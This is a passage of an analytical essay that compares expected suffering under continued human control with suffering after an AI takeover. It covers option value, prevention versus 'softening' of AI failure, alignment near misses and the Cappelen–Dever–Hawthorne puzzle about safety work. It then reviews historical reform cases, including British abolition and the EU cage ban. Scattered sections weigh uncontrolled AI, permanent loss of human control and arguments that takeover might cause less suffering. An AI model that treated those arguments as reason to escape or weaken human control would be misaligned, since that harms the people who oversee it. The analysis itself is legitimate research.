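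The first term covers prevention, the middle term covers anything that makes human control go better, such as laws to protect digital minds, and the last term covers softening. If *C* is zero with and without the action, the formula reduces to Forethought's. The benefit of prevention again depends on the gap between human control and AI failure, so an argument that AI failure would be terrible supports both prevention and softening.

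Forethought comes close to the missing term when it asks whether there is a limit to how bad the future can be. It imagines a hell that uses the resources of the whole solar system, and a gamble that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times as large. It seems at least fairly plausible that the larger hell would be ten times as bad, and one could always enlarge it further, so there is no limit to how bad the future can be. If so, Forethought grants, the best available action might be to make some very bad futures somewhat less bad.

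Option value is part of *K*, so adding a separate bonus for it would count it twice. The hard part is estimating how much difference people's later choices would make.

### Why multiplying the averages goes wrong

Let *S* be the suffering in a human-controlled future if nobody uses the option, and *u* the share of it that people later remove. It is tempting to multiply the average of one by the average of the other. If futures contain 50 units of suffering on average and people remove half on average, the option would seem to be worth 25. But the correct formula is

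E[*Su*] = E[*S*]E[*u*] + Cov(*S*,*u*),

where E stands for an average weighted by probability. The last part, the covariance, is positive if people tend to remove a larger share of the suffering where there is more of it, and negative if they tend to remove a smaller share. The objection that the option is missing where people most need it amounts to a claim that the covariance is negative, because the indifference or disorder that lets suffering grow also keeps people from ending it.

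An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that human control leads to one of two worlds.

| | Probability | Suffering if nobody acts | Share removed | Suffering removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful world | 0.8 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Careless world | 0.2 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |

The average suffering if nobody acts is 48, and the average share removed is 0.73. Multiplying them gives 35.04, but the option is actually worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10 = 9.2. The difference, −25.84, is the covariance between suffering and the share removed. People in the careful world remove 90% of the suffering there, but their world accounts for only 8 of the 48 units in the average. So although the average share removed is 73%, only about 19% of the expected suffering is removed.

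People can also use the option to increase suffering, which makes *u* negative. If people in the careless world added 18% to its suffering instead of removing 5%, they would cancel the careful world's reduction, and the option would be worth nothing on average, even though people used it almost perfectly in four worlds out of five.

The example may be too pessimistic in one respect. All of its severe suffering comes from people who don't care, but caring people can also cause severe suffering by mistake, for instance by misjudging which programs suffer. If the careful world has a probability of 0.7, the remaining 0.1 can go to a mistaken world with 200 units of suffering, nine-tenths of which people later remove. The average suffering then rises to 67, and the option is worth 26.3, almost three times as much as before. The covariance is still negative, at −22.61, but the mistaken world contributes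 18 of the 26.3 units.

How much the option is worth therefore depends heavily on whether the worst human-controlled futures would come from ignorance or from indifference.

### Prevention against softening

In this version of the two-world example, AI failure has a severity of 100 and a probability of 20%, and a prevention project cuts that probability to 19%. The table shows how much suffering the project prevents if one ignores the option, counts it correctly, or multiplies the averages. It also shows how large a cut in the severity of AI failure would prevent the same amount.

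| | Ignoring the option | Counting it correctly | Multiplying the averages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average severity under human control | 48 | 38.8 | 12.96 |
| Suffering saved by the one-point cut | 0.52 | 0.612 | 0.870 |
| Softening that saves as much | 2.6% | 3.06% | 4.35% |
| Saved by the one-point cut if failure severity is 30 | −0.18 | −0.088 | 0.170 |

The option strengthens the case for prevention by adding 0.092 units, or 15% of the correct total of 0.612. In the version with a mistaken world, the one-point cut saves 0.593 units, and the option provides 0.263 of them, or 44%. The rest is saved because human control involves less suffering by default than AI failure.

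Multiplying the averages would mislead a funder about which project to fund. For example, a softening project that costs as much as the prevention project and makes AI failure 4% less severe would save 0.8 units, so it would be the better choice. A funder who multiplied the averages would value prevention at 0.870 units and reject the softening project.

The comparison depends on the probability of AI failure. If failure has a 50% chance, softening needs to cut severity by only about 1.2% to match a one-percentage-point cut in probability. At a 5% chance, it needs to cut severity by about 12%. But a percentage point may also be easier to remove when the risk is high, so pessimists should not necessarily prefer softening. The formula does not include the resources either kind of cut would require.

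Progress in either prevention or softening makes the other less valuable. If softening halved the severity of AI failure to 50, each percentage point of prevention would save 0.112 units instead of 0.612. If prevention halved the probability of failure, each 1% cut in severity would save half as much. Someone who found a cheap and reliable fail-safe measure would have to recalculate the value of prevention.

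The example so far assumes that the futures rescued by prevention are typical human-controlled futures, but they may not be. A society that only just avoids losing control of its AI could be more careless than most, and carelessness about AI may go along with carelessness about suffering. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* touches on this problem, remarking in passing that it matters which world gets saved. If half of the rescued futures were careless, the average severity of all rescued futures would be 95.5 instead of 38.8, and the one-point cut would reduce expected suffering by only 0.045 units. If more than about 52% were careless, the cut would increase expected suffering.

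The three-term formula can account for this, though it is easy to miss. The first term is still a gain of 0.612, but the middle term is a loss of 0.567 because the rescued futures raise the average severity under human control from 38.8 to 39.5. An analyst who calculated only the first term would overstate the benefit more than thirteenfold. Prevention work that also made societies more careful would have the opposite effect.

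The largest savings in this example also come from the middle term. Moving one percentage point of human-controlled futures from the careless world to the careful one would save 1.5 units overall, about two and a half times as much as the one-point cut in AI failure. This is partly because the example assumes the careless world is very bad. Nobody knows how to make such a shift or what it would cost. But someone trying to reduce suffering who considers only prevention and softening could miss the work that would do the most good.

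### When the answer is negative

If the severity of AI failure is 30, prevention increases expected suffering in the two-world example. Each percentage point of prevention adds 0.088 units, although multiplying the averages still gives a saving of 0.170. The correct figure changes sign at a severity of 38.8, but without the option it would change sign at 48. The option therefore changes whether prevention reduces or increases suffering only if severity is between 38.8 and 48. Outside that range it changes only the size of the effect, which may still matter to a funder. The example uses invented numbers, so it can't establish where the severity of real AI failures would fall.

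These calculations also count only suffering, so they leave out the people an AI failure might kill, the freedom any survivors would lose, and the good that humans might otherwise do. A negative result would be a reason to spend money on softening or on better human institutions instead of prevention, but it would not justify making AI failure or human extinction more likely.

The critics of the option-value argument themselves oppose increasing extinction risk. The forum post expressly rejects even considering it, and DiGiovanni, who doubts that reducing extinction risk has a robustly positive expected value, gives several reasons against it. Disruptive or violent action would badly tarnish the cause of compassionately reducing suffering, so it would backfire even for someone who thought extinction good in principle. Altruists also have strong reasons to cooperate with people who hold other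 values, almost all of whom want humanity to survive.

DiGiovanni adds that attempts to raise extinction risk could instead cause a catastrophe that people survive. Such a catastrophe could damage global cooperation without slowing technology much, and make the survivors' values less humane. Moral uncertainty and common sense also weigh against extreme action. For people who are unconvinced by the case for reducing extinction risk, DiGiovanni recommends working on reducing suffering directly and looking for projects that people with different moral views can support.

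DiGiovanni's reasons are about extinction, but they apply at least as strongly to AI failure, because a deliberate attempt to make humans lose control of AI could also end in a near miss.

Another reason for caution is that such models easily produce extreme conclusions. Forethought considers a view on which an ordinary, pleasant utopia is already close to the best possible future, while badness has no limit. About 10²² star systems are within reach. On this view, humanity's survival has negative expected value if there is more than roughly a one in 10²² chance that someone would use all of them to produce as much badness as possible. The verdict would therefore depend on a probability too small for anyone to estimate.

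### Published estimates

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give one of the few numerical estimates of option value. They modeled their considerations about whether future people would decide well and found that, in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07 if the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. They judged the option value of reducing extinction risk to be "probably fairly moderate", with a lot of uncertainty.

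A rough benchmark makes 0.07 easier to interpret. Suppose the value of the future follows a bell curve centered on zero, which fits their interval, though they do not say they used one. A perfect decision-maker who called off every future with a negative value would raise the average from 0 to about 0.22, and 0.07 is about a third of that. The result would be 0.07 if future people had a one-in-three chance of stopping any bad future, however bad. It would also be 0.07 if they usually stopped the mildly bad futures but hardly ever the worst ones, which fits the rest of the article better.

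The article's text does not give the inputs behind the figure, so a reader cannot tell which of these patterns it reflects. The difference matters greatly to someone with a suffering-focused view, because an option that prevents mildly bad futures could have the same average value as one that sometimes prevents the worst, yet leave nearly all the extreme suffering in place.

The estimate also covers only the narrow option of staying out of space, and it compares colonization with a future that has no value or disvalue, rather than with AI failure. It therefore cannot be used as the value of the broad option in the formula above.

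Another estimate by Brauner and Grosse-Holz is closer to the broad option. It compares the suffering humanity would relieve elsewhere in the universe with the suffering it would create. They assume a 20% chance that people would discover, on reflection, that the universe is already full of beings who matter morally. In that case, altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on reducing existing harm. They also assume that future people will devote 40 times as many resources to aims that people today would approve of after reflection as to directly opposed aims. On these assumptions, humanity would relieve about twice as much harm as it deliberately created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the inputs wild guesses and the result an upper bound, because there might not be enough suffering elsewhere to use all those resources.

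DiGiovanni accepts the other inputs but thinks that 10 to 1 is the highest ratio anyone can justify, because future people may cause a great deal of suffering even when they try to help others, for example by spreading life. At that ratio, humanity creates more than twice as much harm as it relieves. Harm and relief balance at 21 to 1, and there is no good evidence on whether the real ratio would be higher or lower.

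In a third model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a future in which today's mix of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreads into space, counting both happiness and suffering. If each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, the outcome is good on balance, mostly because of happy humans. If each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, the outcome is bad, because small wild animals count for much more. A creature with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human would count a hundredth as much as a human, instead of a ten-thousandth as much. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that other assumptions they have little confidence in, such as how likely people are to improve the lives of wild animals, could also reverse the result.

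## Suffering under human control compared with suffering after AI failure

Preventing an AI failure reduces suffering only if the people who stay in control cause less of it than the AI would have. Nobody can observe either future, so writers who compare them describe how each might produce suffering and guess which would produce more. They largely agree about the possible sources but not about the totals, and the most detailed comparison leans slightly toward more suffering under human control.

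### Where the suffering would come from

Gloor sorts bad outcomes into controlled AI gone bad, near misses and uncontrolled AI. In the first, the makers give an AI exactly the goals they want, but the goals are harmful. They might make it care only about humans, so that it ignores suffering in animals and software. They might use it to punish people they regard as sinners. Or they might give everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to rule, with no laws about what happens there, and some of those rulers would be psychopaths.

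An AI with kind goals could still cause suffering. One told to create as much happiness as possible would prefer to avoid suffering, but it might still use workers that suffer if a gentler design took resources away from creating happy minds. Gloor suggests that an AI willing to compromise with those who want to reduce suffering might avoid most of this harm by giving up perhaps no more than 15% of the happy simulations it would otherwise run.

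Preventing AI failure does not stop people from using AI in these ways, but they could change their minds later unless they had made their rule permanent.

Gloor's main example of a near miss is an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with human-like beings living in conditions meant to be good for them. If a programming error makes the conditions bad, the AI fills the universe with miserable creatures instead. Even an AI that cares about the right beings in the right way could do terrible things if its basic assumptions about the world were wrong.

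Unless an uncontrolled AI's design imitates the brain, its goals probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, and any suffering is a by-product of its work, research or wars. Gloor therefore argues that an AI with a modest goal might cause more suffering than one with an ambitious goal. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can use all matter for that purpose, so it would devote relatively little to research simulations. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip, or to keep its own reward signal high, has almost no other use for a galaxy's resources and could go on simulating possible threats indefinitely. Gloor adds, however, that other AIs may find it easier to compromise with an AI whose goal is modest.

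### Suffering that AI could prevent

People who control a powerful AI could also use it to prevent suffering that would otherwise occur. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, give competition as one source of such suffering. They discuss Bostrom's worry that most minds might become digital copies of human brains that work all the time. If anxious or unhappy copies turned out to be the most productive, employers who wanted happy workers would lose business to those who didn't care, and the result could be terrible even though nobody wanted it. A superintelligent AI with no rivals could stop this competition.

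It could also restrain cruelty. Better technology might let sadists heal their victims and hurt them again, or let companies fill games with sentient characters who exist to be killed. A player of a computer game today may kill thousands of opponents, so sentient characters could greatly outnumber players.

Sotala and Gloor expect work on aligning AI with human values to generally reduce s-risks too, because most people would not want such futures. Their argument is strongest for competition, which traps people in an outcome they dislike. It is weaker for violent games, because people enjoy them. Preventing the characters' suffering would require someone to notice it and the players to care.

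Sotala and Gloor also give a reason to expect that workers created by an AI after a failure would be unhappy. They cite a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive ones encourage people to play, explore and build skills and friendships. An AI that kept all power for itself might want workers who avoided damage but have no use for workers who made friends. It could then create minds that felt fear and distress but very little joy. This is speculative, since an AI might be able to build workers that avoid damage without feeling anything.

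### Tomasik's comparison

Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* uses admittedly made-up numbers to compare a rogue AI with an AI guided by human values. The table gives these numbers in units of suffering, so a minus sign means suffering prevented.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-guided AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workers, virtual scientists and internal programs | 20 | 30 |
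| Experiments and research simulations | 80 | 60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | – | 3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | 15 |
| Unforeseen ways to make the physical universe larger | 100 | 70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | −50 |
| **Total** | **210** | **228.2** |

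Humans would cause less suffering in research than a paperclip-making AI because they have some empathy, which already leads them to try to reduce pain in animal experiments. They would cause slightly more suffering among workers because human values are more varied than paperclip production and may need more sentient programs to serve them. Simulated lives also need constant computation, while a paperclip needs no further attention once it is made.

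The largest difference comes from simulations that people would run because they enjoy or value them. Tomasik thinks most of these would contain no intense suffering, but there might be an enormous number of them, and some could be horrific. The suffering could be incidental, as when spiders eat insects on the ceiling during a simulated party. A paperclip factory, by contrast, might run on a fixed routine with few accidents and no hunger or predators, so it might need very few conscious minds.

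The totals differ by less than 9%, and Tomasik warns of "huge error bars". If every figure could be half or twice as large, the rogue AI's total could lie between 105 and 420, and the human-guided total between about 39 and 531. The comparison therefore gives almost no evidence about which future is worse.

The table is more useful for seeing what could change the answer. The 50 units it subtracts for unforeseen ways to reduce suffering are its closest equivalent to option value. Without them, the human-guided total would be about 278, so they reduce suffering by 18% and close nearly three-quarters of the gap between the two futures. A law that prevented a fifth of the suffering in valued simulations would remove another 20 units, leaving less suffering under human guidance than after AI failure, unless Tomasik's figure of 100 for those simulations already allows for such laws.

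The kind of AI that takes over makes a bigger difference. The estimate of 100 units of suffering from enlarging the universe applies to an AI that wants more of something. An AI that wanted less of something, such as cancer, might try to shrink the universe, which Tomasik suggests could prevent 50 units of suffering. Replacing the 100 units added with 50 prevented would lower the rogue AI's total from 210 to 60. Changing an AI's goals in this way would be a form of softening, and its effect would be eight times the gap between the two original totals.

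DiGiovanni, writing about extinction, very tentatively concluded that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans if it colonized space. But DiGiovanni cites Tomasik's essay for the reasoning, so this conclusion adds little independent evidence.

### A worse future with less suffering in it

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the opposite conclusion. They think that under nearly all moral views, human-guided expansion into space would be better than expansion by an AI with arbitrary values, and that this gives people who are pessimistic about humanity an extra reason to work on alignment.

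Their algebra for non-human civilizations shows why someone with a suffering-focused view might disagree. They assume that such a civilization would produce a worse ratio of good to bad than humans would, but also less of anything that matters to us. Suppose humans would produce 90 units of good and 10 of suffering, while an AI would produce equal amounts of good and suffering but only a tenth as much in total. The AI would then produce 5 units of each. Most people would much prefer the human future, even though it contains twice as much suffering. If the AI's total were half the human total, it would produce 25 units of suffering, and the human future would have both more good and less suffering. The two futures contain equal suffering when the AI's total is a fifth of the human total.

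So an AI can have worse values than humans and still cause less suffering, because it creates fewer minds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that optimists and pessimists about human expansion would rank futures in the same order, but they admit that this may be wrong. In the example, the assumption fails whenever the AI creates less than a fifth as many minds as humans would.

### If humans don't expand, who will?

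DiGiovanni offers a simple test for people who think human expansion into space would do more harm than good. If humans die out, another species or civilization might expand instead. Let *p* be the chance that this happens, and let *x* be how many times as bad their expansion would be. If human expansion would cause *h* units of suffering, then extinction leads to an expected *pxh* units. Preventing extinction reduces suffering only if *pxh* is greater than *h*, which means that

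*x* > 1/*p*.

If there is a one in five chance that others will expand into space, they would have to be more than five times as bad as humans for preventing human extinction to reduce expected suffering. DiGiovanni thinks even this test overstates the case for preventing extinction. Another species on Earth would probably need millions of years to develop the technology, and extraterrestrials might need billions. By then, less of the universe would be within reach, so they could do less harm.

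An AI that had taken over would face no such delay. Tomasik, too, expects almost any sufficiently advanced AI to colonize space, except perhaps one designed to prefer simple plans that don't need a galaxy's resources. If *p* is 0.95, the AI only has to be slightly worse than humans, about 1.05 times as bad, for prevention to reduce suffering.

The test assumes that humans would expand. If they might not, the threshold for *x* is even lower. Let *q* be the chance of human expansion, and assume that futures without expansion contain no suffering. Prevention then reduces suffering if *x* is greater than *q*/*p*. With a 70% chance of human expansion and a 95% chance of AI expansion, *x* has to exceed 0.74. It is about 0.92 based on Tomasik's totals, so prevention would reduce suffering even though AI expansion would be slightly less bad than human expansion.

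The narrow option could change the comparison in this way, but the calculation makes the option look better than it is. Careful people would be the most likely to decide against expanding, so the expansions that still happened would be worse than average.

### Suffering that humans might relieve elsewhere

Humans in space might also relieve suffering that was already there. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate, with its ratio of 40 to 1 between helpful and harmful effort, 1/40 of the resources, or 2.5%, create suffering. The share that relieves it is the 20% chance that there is any to relieve, times the quarter of helpful resources that would then go to relieving it, times the helpful share of the total:

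0.20 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 4.9%.

They round this to 5%. With DiGiovanni's ratio of 10 to 1, relief falls slightly, to 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 4.5%, but harm rises to 10%. The ratio matters so much because all the harmful spending creates suffering, while on average only a twentieth of the helpful spending relieves any.

The 20% figure also matters. At 40 to 1, relief and harm balance if there is about a 10% chance that the universe already contains beings who matter morally. At 10 to 1, the chance would have to be about 44%. Nobody knows enough about life elsewhere, or about what people will come to care about, to choose between these figures.

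After an AI failure, suffering elsewhere would probably end only by accident, for instance if the AI dismantled an inhabited planet for raw materials. Human control has the advantage that people could deliberately rescue beings elsewhere. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate leaves out most of the harm that Gloor and Tomasik worry about. They assume that the resources future people use for themselves have no effect, on average, on beings that already exist elsewhere, and they do not count workers or game characters who suffer as a by-product. Humanity could rescue many distant animals and still cause far more suffering in its own computers.

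### Prevention that stops halfway

Progress on alignment might not reduce suffering steadily. An AI with random goals is very unlikely to create tormented humans by accident, because most things it might make, such as paperclips, are nothing like humans. A fully controlled AI is also fairly safe, in Tomasik's view, because people would notice mistakes and correct them. The danger may be greatest in between, when an AI's goals are close to human values but humans can no longer change those goals.

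Tomasik imagines designers who want vast numbers of happy simulated lives. To save computing power, their AI leaves out some detail, and the simulated people develop mental disorders or cannot cope with their alien surroundings. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI trying to learn human values could give too much weight to values people once held. For example, some people in Victorian London opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams, and they thought preventing those dreams mattered more than relieving the mother's pain.

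A few near misses could outweigh the benefit of many alignment successes, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an uncontrolled AI causes 100 units of suffering, a near miss causes 1,000, and human control leads to 40. Alignment work that turns an uncontrolled AI into a controlled one prevents 60 units, but work that produces a near miss instead adds 900. The work would therefore increase expected suffering if more than one in 16 of the failures it changed became near misses. Further work that turned a near miss into human control would prevent 960 units, so the example supports finishing alignment work rather than avoiding it.

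No one has good evidence about how often near misses would occur or how bad they would be. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they don't closely resemble the AI with random goals. Training on human writing could make near misses more likely, but it could also make it easier for people to teach an AI what they mean.

Gloor recommends solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress is less likely to cause one. For example, researchers could either describe an AI's goal explicitly or tell the AI to work out what people would want. They could compare what happens when each approach goes wrong and develop the one that fails less badly, even if the other had a slightly better chance of complete success.

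Sotala and Gloor discuss a more specific safeguard from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. If an AI contains a complete description of what humans value, a small error could make it pursue the exact opposite. Designers could avoid this by never giving the AI a complete description, so it would lack the information to work out which outcomes humans would find worse than death. But such an AI could not be trusted to build a utopia on its own.

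### Failing later, with a stronger AI

Prevention could also make things worse by delaying a failure. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further. A considerate onlooker should therefore refuse to give it to her.

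Cappelen and colleagues build the same argument for AI from four premises. The first is that a safety failure will happen sooner or later. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be. The third is that safety work increases how powerful we should expect AI to be at that first failure. The fourth is that people should not do things they expect to make matters worse. The premises imply that people should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a philosophical puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false.

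An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible programmers, regulators and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. They add that even if AI's protective and destructive powers grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would sometimes favor destruction, and would do more damage as those powers grew.

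These are good reasons to doubt that any safeguard will work forever against ever more powerful systems, but they don't make failure certain. Suppose that a failure now would cause 50 units of suffering, while safety work would lead either to a later failure with 100 units or to lasting human control with 10. Safety work is worthwhile if the chance of the later failure is below about 44%. That condition is demanding, but much easier to meet than perfect safety.

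Another reply is that later failures also count, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town becomes the first target. Yet you should obviously save the village. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but point out that a small disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. They agree that the overall effect of safety measures in such cases is complicated.

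Another strategy is to accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation, and it includes much of what suffering reducers call softening. They doubt that mitigation can keep up with the damage a very powerful AI could do, and they argue that it can backfire if it makes the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose that damage rises with the square of an AI's power. A failure that is certain to happen at power 5 causes 25 units of damage, but one that is equally likely to happen at power 2 or power 8 causes 34 on average. Softening is therefore open to the same objection as prevention. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures work well both for preventing failures and for limiting their damage.

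The argument against preventing AI failure is weaker if failure means a permanent loss of human control. Cappelen and colleagues count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths as a failure. People could survive such a disaster, stay in control and become more careful, so safety work that prevented it might deprive them of a useful warning. After a permanent takeover, they would have no second chance. The AI could also keep making itself more powerful, so its strength when it took over might have little effect on how much suffering it caused over the next million years. Delaying a takeover would at least give people more time to develop fail-safe measures.

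Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible responses to their argument that safety work could lead to a worse failure later, when AI is more powerful. If people limited how powerful AI became while they worked on safety, the work would no longer have that effect.

### What the scenarios cannot settle

The published comparisons are less independent than they look. Sotala and Gloor reuse much of Gloor's earlier account of how AI could cause suffering, and Tomasik commented on drafts by DiGiovanni and by Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Agreement among them about the main sources of suffering could reflect shared reading as much as separate reasoning. Tomasik says his own list could be missing something important, and the same is true of the others.

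Nobody knows which programs can suffer, and the answer could change which future is worse. If only minds much like ours can suffer, an uncontrolled AI might create relatively few of them, while humans might create many for company. If very simple programs can suffer, the software running either future could contain a great deal of suffering, and the comparison would depend more on how much of that software there was and whether anyone cared about its welfare.

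The totals also depend on what people will choose. Tomasik's largest figure for the human-guided future comes from simulations that people would run for enjoyment or because they thought them valuable. An analyst can work out how much suffering a ban on sentient game characters might prevent, but not whether players would accept less realistic opponents to spare those characters.

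## The historical record of societies that could reduce suffering

History provides some evidence on whether people in control would choose to reduce suffering, because people have had the power to reduce it before. The British Parliament had the power to free people enslaved by British subjects, and modern governments can change how farmers keep animals. People are also gaining some power over the lives of wild animals, and they already decide how to treat AI systems that might be able to suffer.

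### The British abolition of slavery

British ships carried more than three million Africans into slavery in the eighteenth century, according to historian James Walvin's *Abolishing the slave trade*. Gresham College's *Slavery and the British Economy* puts the number at 832,047 between 1751 and 1775, 43% of all captives shipped in those years.

In 1787, British campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Slavery continued in the colonies, and Parliament did not pass a law to end it until 28 August 1833. That law freed more than 800,000 people, as Anson and Bennett describe in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, but most of them had to keep working for their former owners as largely unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. About fifty years passed between the first national campaign and freedom.

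The British government paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to slave-owners, or about £25 for each person freed. This was about 40% of its annual budget, according to the website Our History, and taxpayers did not finish repaying the debt until 2015. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the real theft was from the enslaved, but that paying the owners was the only practical and peaceful way to free them. If so, ending other cruelties may also require paying the people who profit from them.

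Britain's ban did not end the Atlantic slave trade. Portuguese and Brazilian traders took the lead, followed by Spanish ones, and more Africans crossed the ocean as captives in the 1820s than in any decade except the 1780s. The Royal Navy spent much of the nineteenth century chasing slave ships.

Enslaved people had no vote in Parliament, but they could tell the British public what slavery was like and make it hard to maintain. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read autobiography in 1789. A large revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 helped persuade politicians in London that slavery could not continue.

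Historians disagree about why Britain abolished slavery. Early accounts credited a moral campaign by a small group of philanthropists. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that the Caribbean plantations were in decline and that Britain gave up slavery because it no longer paid. Many historians now dispute the evidence for that decline. Christopher Brown argues that the fight against slavery gave Britain "moral capital" that it could draw on as its empire grew. He also thinks the movement grew out of the political crisis around the American Revolution and might not have arisen without it.

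The dispute affects how strongly abolition suggests that people will make sacrifices for others. If Williams was right, Britain stopped doing something cruel once it had little to lose, so the evidence is weak. If the moral campaign was decisive, the evidence is much stronger. If Brown is right, people can come to care enough, but nobody should count on it.

The compensation and the naval campaign are weaker evidence against a purely economic explanation than they first seem. The £20 million mostly moved money from British taxpayers to British slave-owners, so it is a better measure of the owners' political strength than of what the country gave up. Once British planters could no longer buy captives, they had a selfish reason to want the navy to stop their foreign competitors from doing so.

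### Farm animals and the European cage ban

Farm animals cannot write about their suffering or organize a revolt, so they depend entirely on people to act for them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated in 2018 that there were three to four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every living human. They also estimated that 93% of farmed animals lived on factory farms, and thought that conditions there probably made the animals' lives not worth living. Meat consumption per person had been growing for more than fifty years.

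The European Union's attempt to ban cages shows what can happen to a reform even after the authorities have agreed to it. In 2018 the charity Compassion in World Farming launched the End the Cage Age campaign, and nearly 1.4 million people signed its petition. Because the petition was a European Citizens' Initiative, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had to answer it. In June 2021 the Commission promised, in *Commission to propose phasing out of cages for farm animals*, to propose a law by the end of 2023 that would phase out cages for laying hens, sows, calves, rabbits, quail, ducks and geese. *A historic day for animal welfare in Europe* (Hutchinson, 2021) reported that this would affect more than 300 million animals and that the Commission would study whether the law could take effect from 2027.

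In October 2023 a vice-president of the Commission told the European Parliament that the Commission would propose only rules on transporting animals that year. The umbrella group Eurogroup for Animals protested in its *ECI complaint letter* (2023) that this contradicted the promise. The Commission's plans for 2024 also omitted the cage ban, and two members of the European Parliament, Wallace and Daly (2023), asked why in *Absence of legislative proposal re End the Cage Age ECI initiative*.

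The campaigners sued in March 2024. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not setting a new timetable, the Danish outlet Økologisk Nu reported in *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). But the court did not order a ban. *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), from the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, explains that the duty lasts only as long as the Commission still intends to act. The institute also worries that the ruling could discourage the Commission from setting dates for future promises. The Commission owes this duty to citizens who sign petitions, and the hens benefit only if those citizens keep pressing.

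The EU may still ban cages for hens. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) describes a leaked draft that the Commission planned to present on 9 December 2026. Existing producers would have 12 years to convert, or until 2040 if the law takes effect in 2028. The draft would also end the routine killing of day-old male chicks, about 330 million a year, after a five-year transition for most hatcheries. Økologisk Nu reports that the Commission plans new rules for pigs by July 2027 but has left out ducks and rabbits.

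If this timetable holds, the last hens will leave their cages 22 years after the campaign began. About 135.2 million EU hens lived in cages in 2025, so each year of delay at that level means another 135 million years of hen life in cages. The Commission provisionally estimates that the reform would add only about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. If producers passed on exactly that cost, someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more. Individual farmers would face larger costs because they would have to replace their buildings. Even so, the reform would cost Europeans as a whole very little, and that has not been enough to make it quick.

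The record is better than the delay alone suggests. In 2025, 34.5% of the EU's hens were caged, so almost two-thirds already lived outside cages before any EU-wide ban. People can reduce suffering in small steps while a larger reform is delayed.

### Wild animals

Wild animals greatly outnumber farm animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that for every human there are about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. In many small species, parents produce far more young than can survive, and most of the young die early and painfully. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say too little is known to judge whether the average wild animal's life is good or bad, but they expect the total to be negative on most views that count each animal's welfare.

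People can already reduce a few causes of this suffering. European authorities have dropped vaccine baits from aircraft to immunize foxes against rabies. In the twentieth century, American officials released vast numbers of sterile flies to drive out the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living cattle and deer. The foxes and deer benefited, but the authorities were trying to protect people, pets and livestock. Better biotechnology could make much larger interventions possible.

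No large political movement demands that governments use these tools for the animals' own sake, so there is no timetable against which to judge delay. Conservationists mostly try to protect species and habitats rather than spare individual animals pain, and many people value nature because humans leave it alone. Caution is also sensible, since saving animals from disease may only leave more of them to starve. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the inaction comes from indifference and how much from caution.

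Wild animal suffering counts against the argument that people in control will reduce suffering once they understand it. Biologists have long known that in many species most young die soon after birth. Most people who learn this do not conclude that anyone should do something about it. If people who settle space share this attitude, they might spread wildlife to other planets because they love it.

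### AI systems that might be able to suffer

Nobody knows whether AI systems suffer, and American legislators have responded mainly by trying to settle the question in advance. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that four states ban legal personhood for AI (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) and that similar bills have been introduced in 12 states since 2022. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and the debate over it was mostly about rights for nature and animals. Tennessee's lawmakers excluded AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

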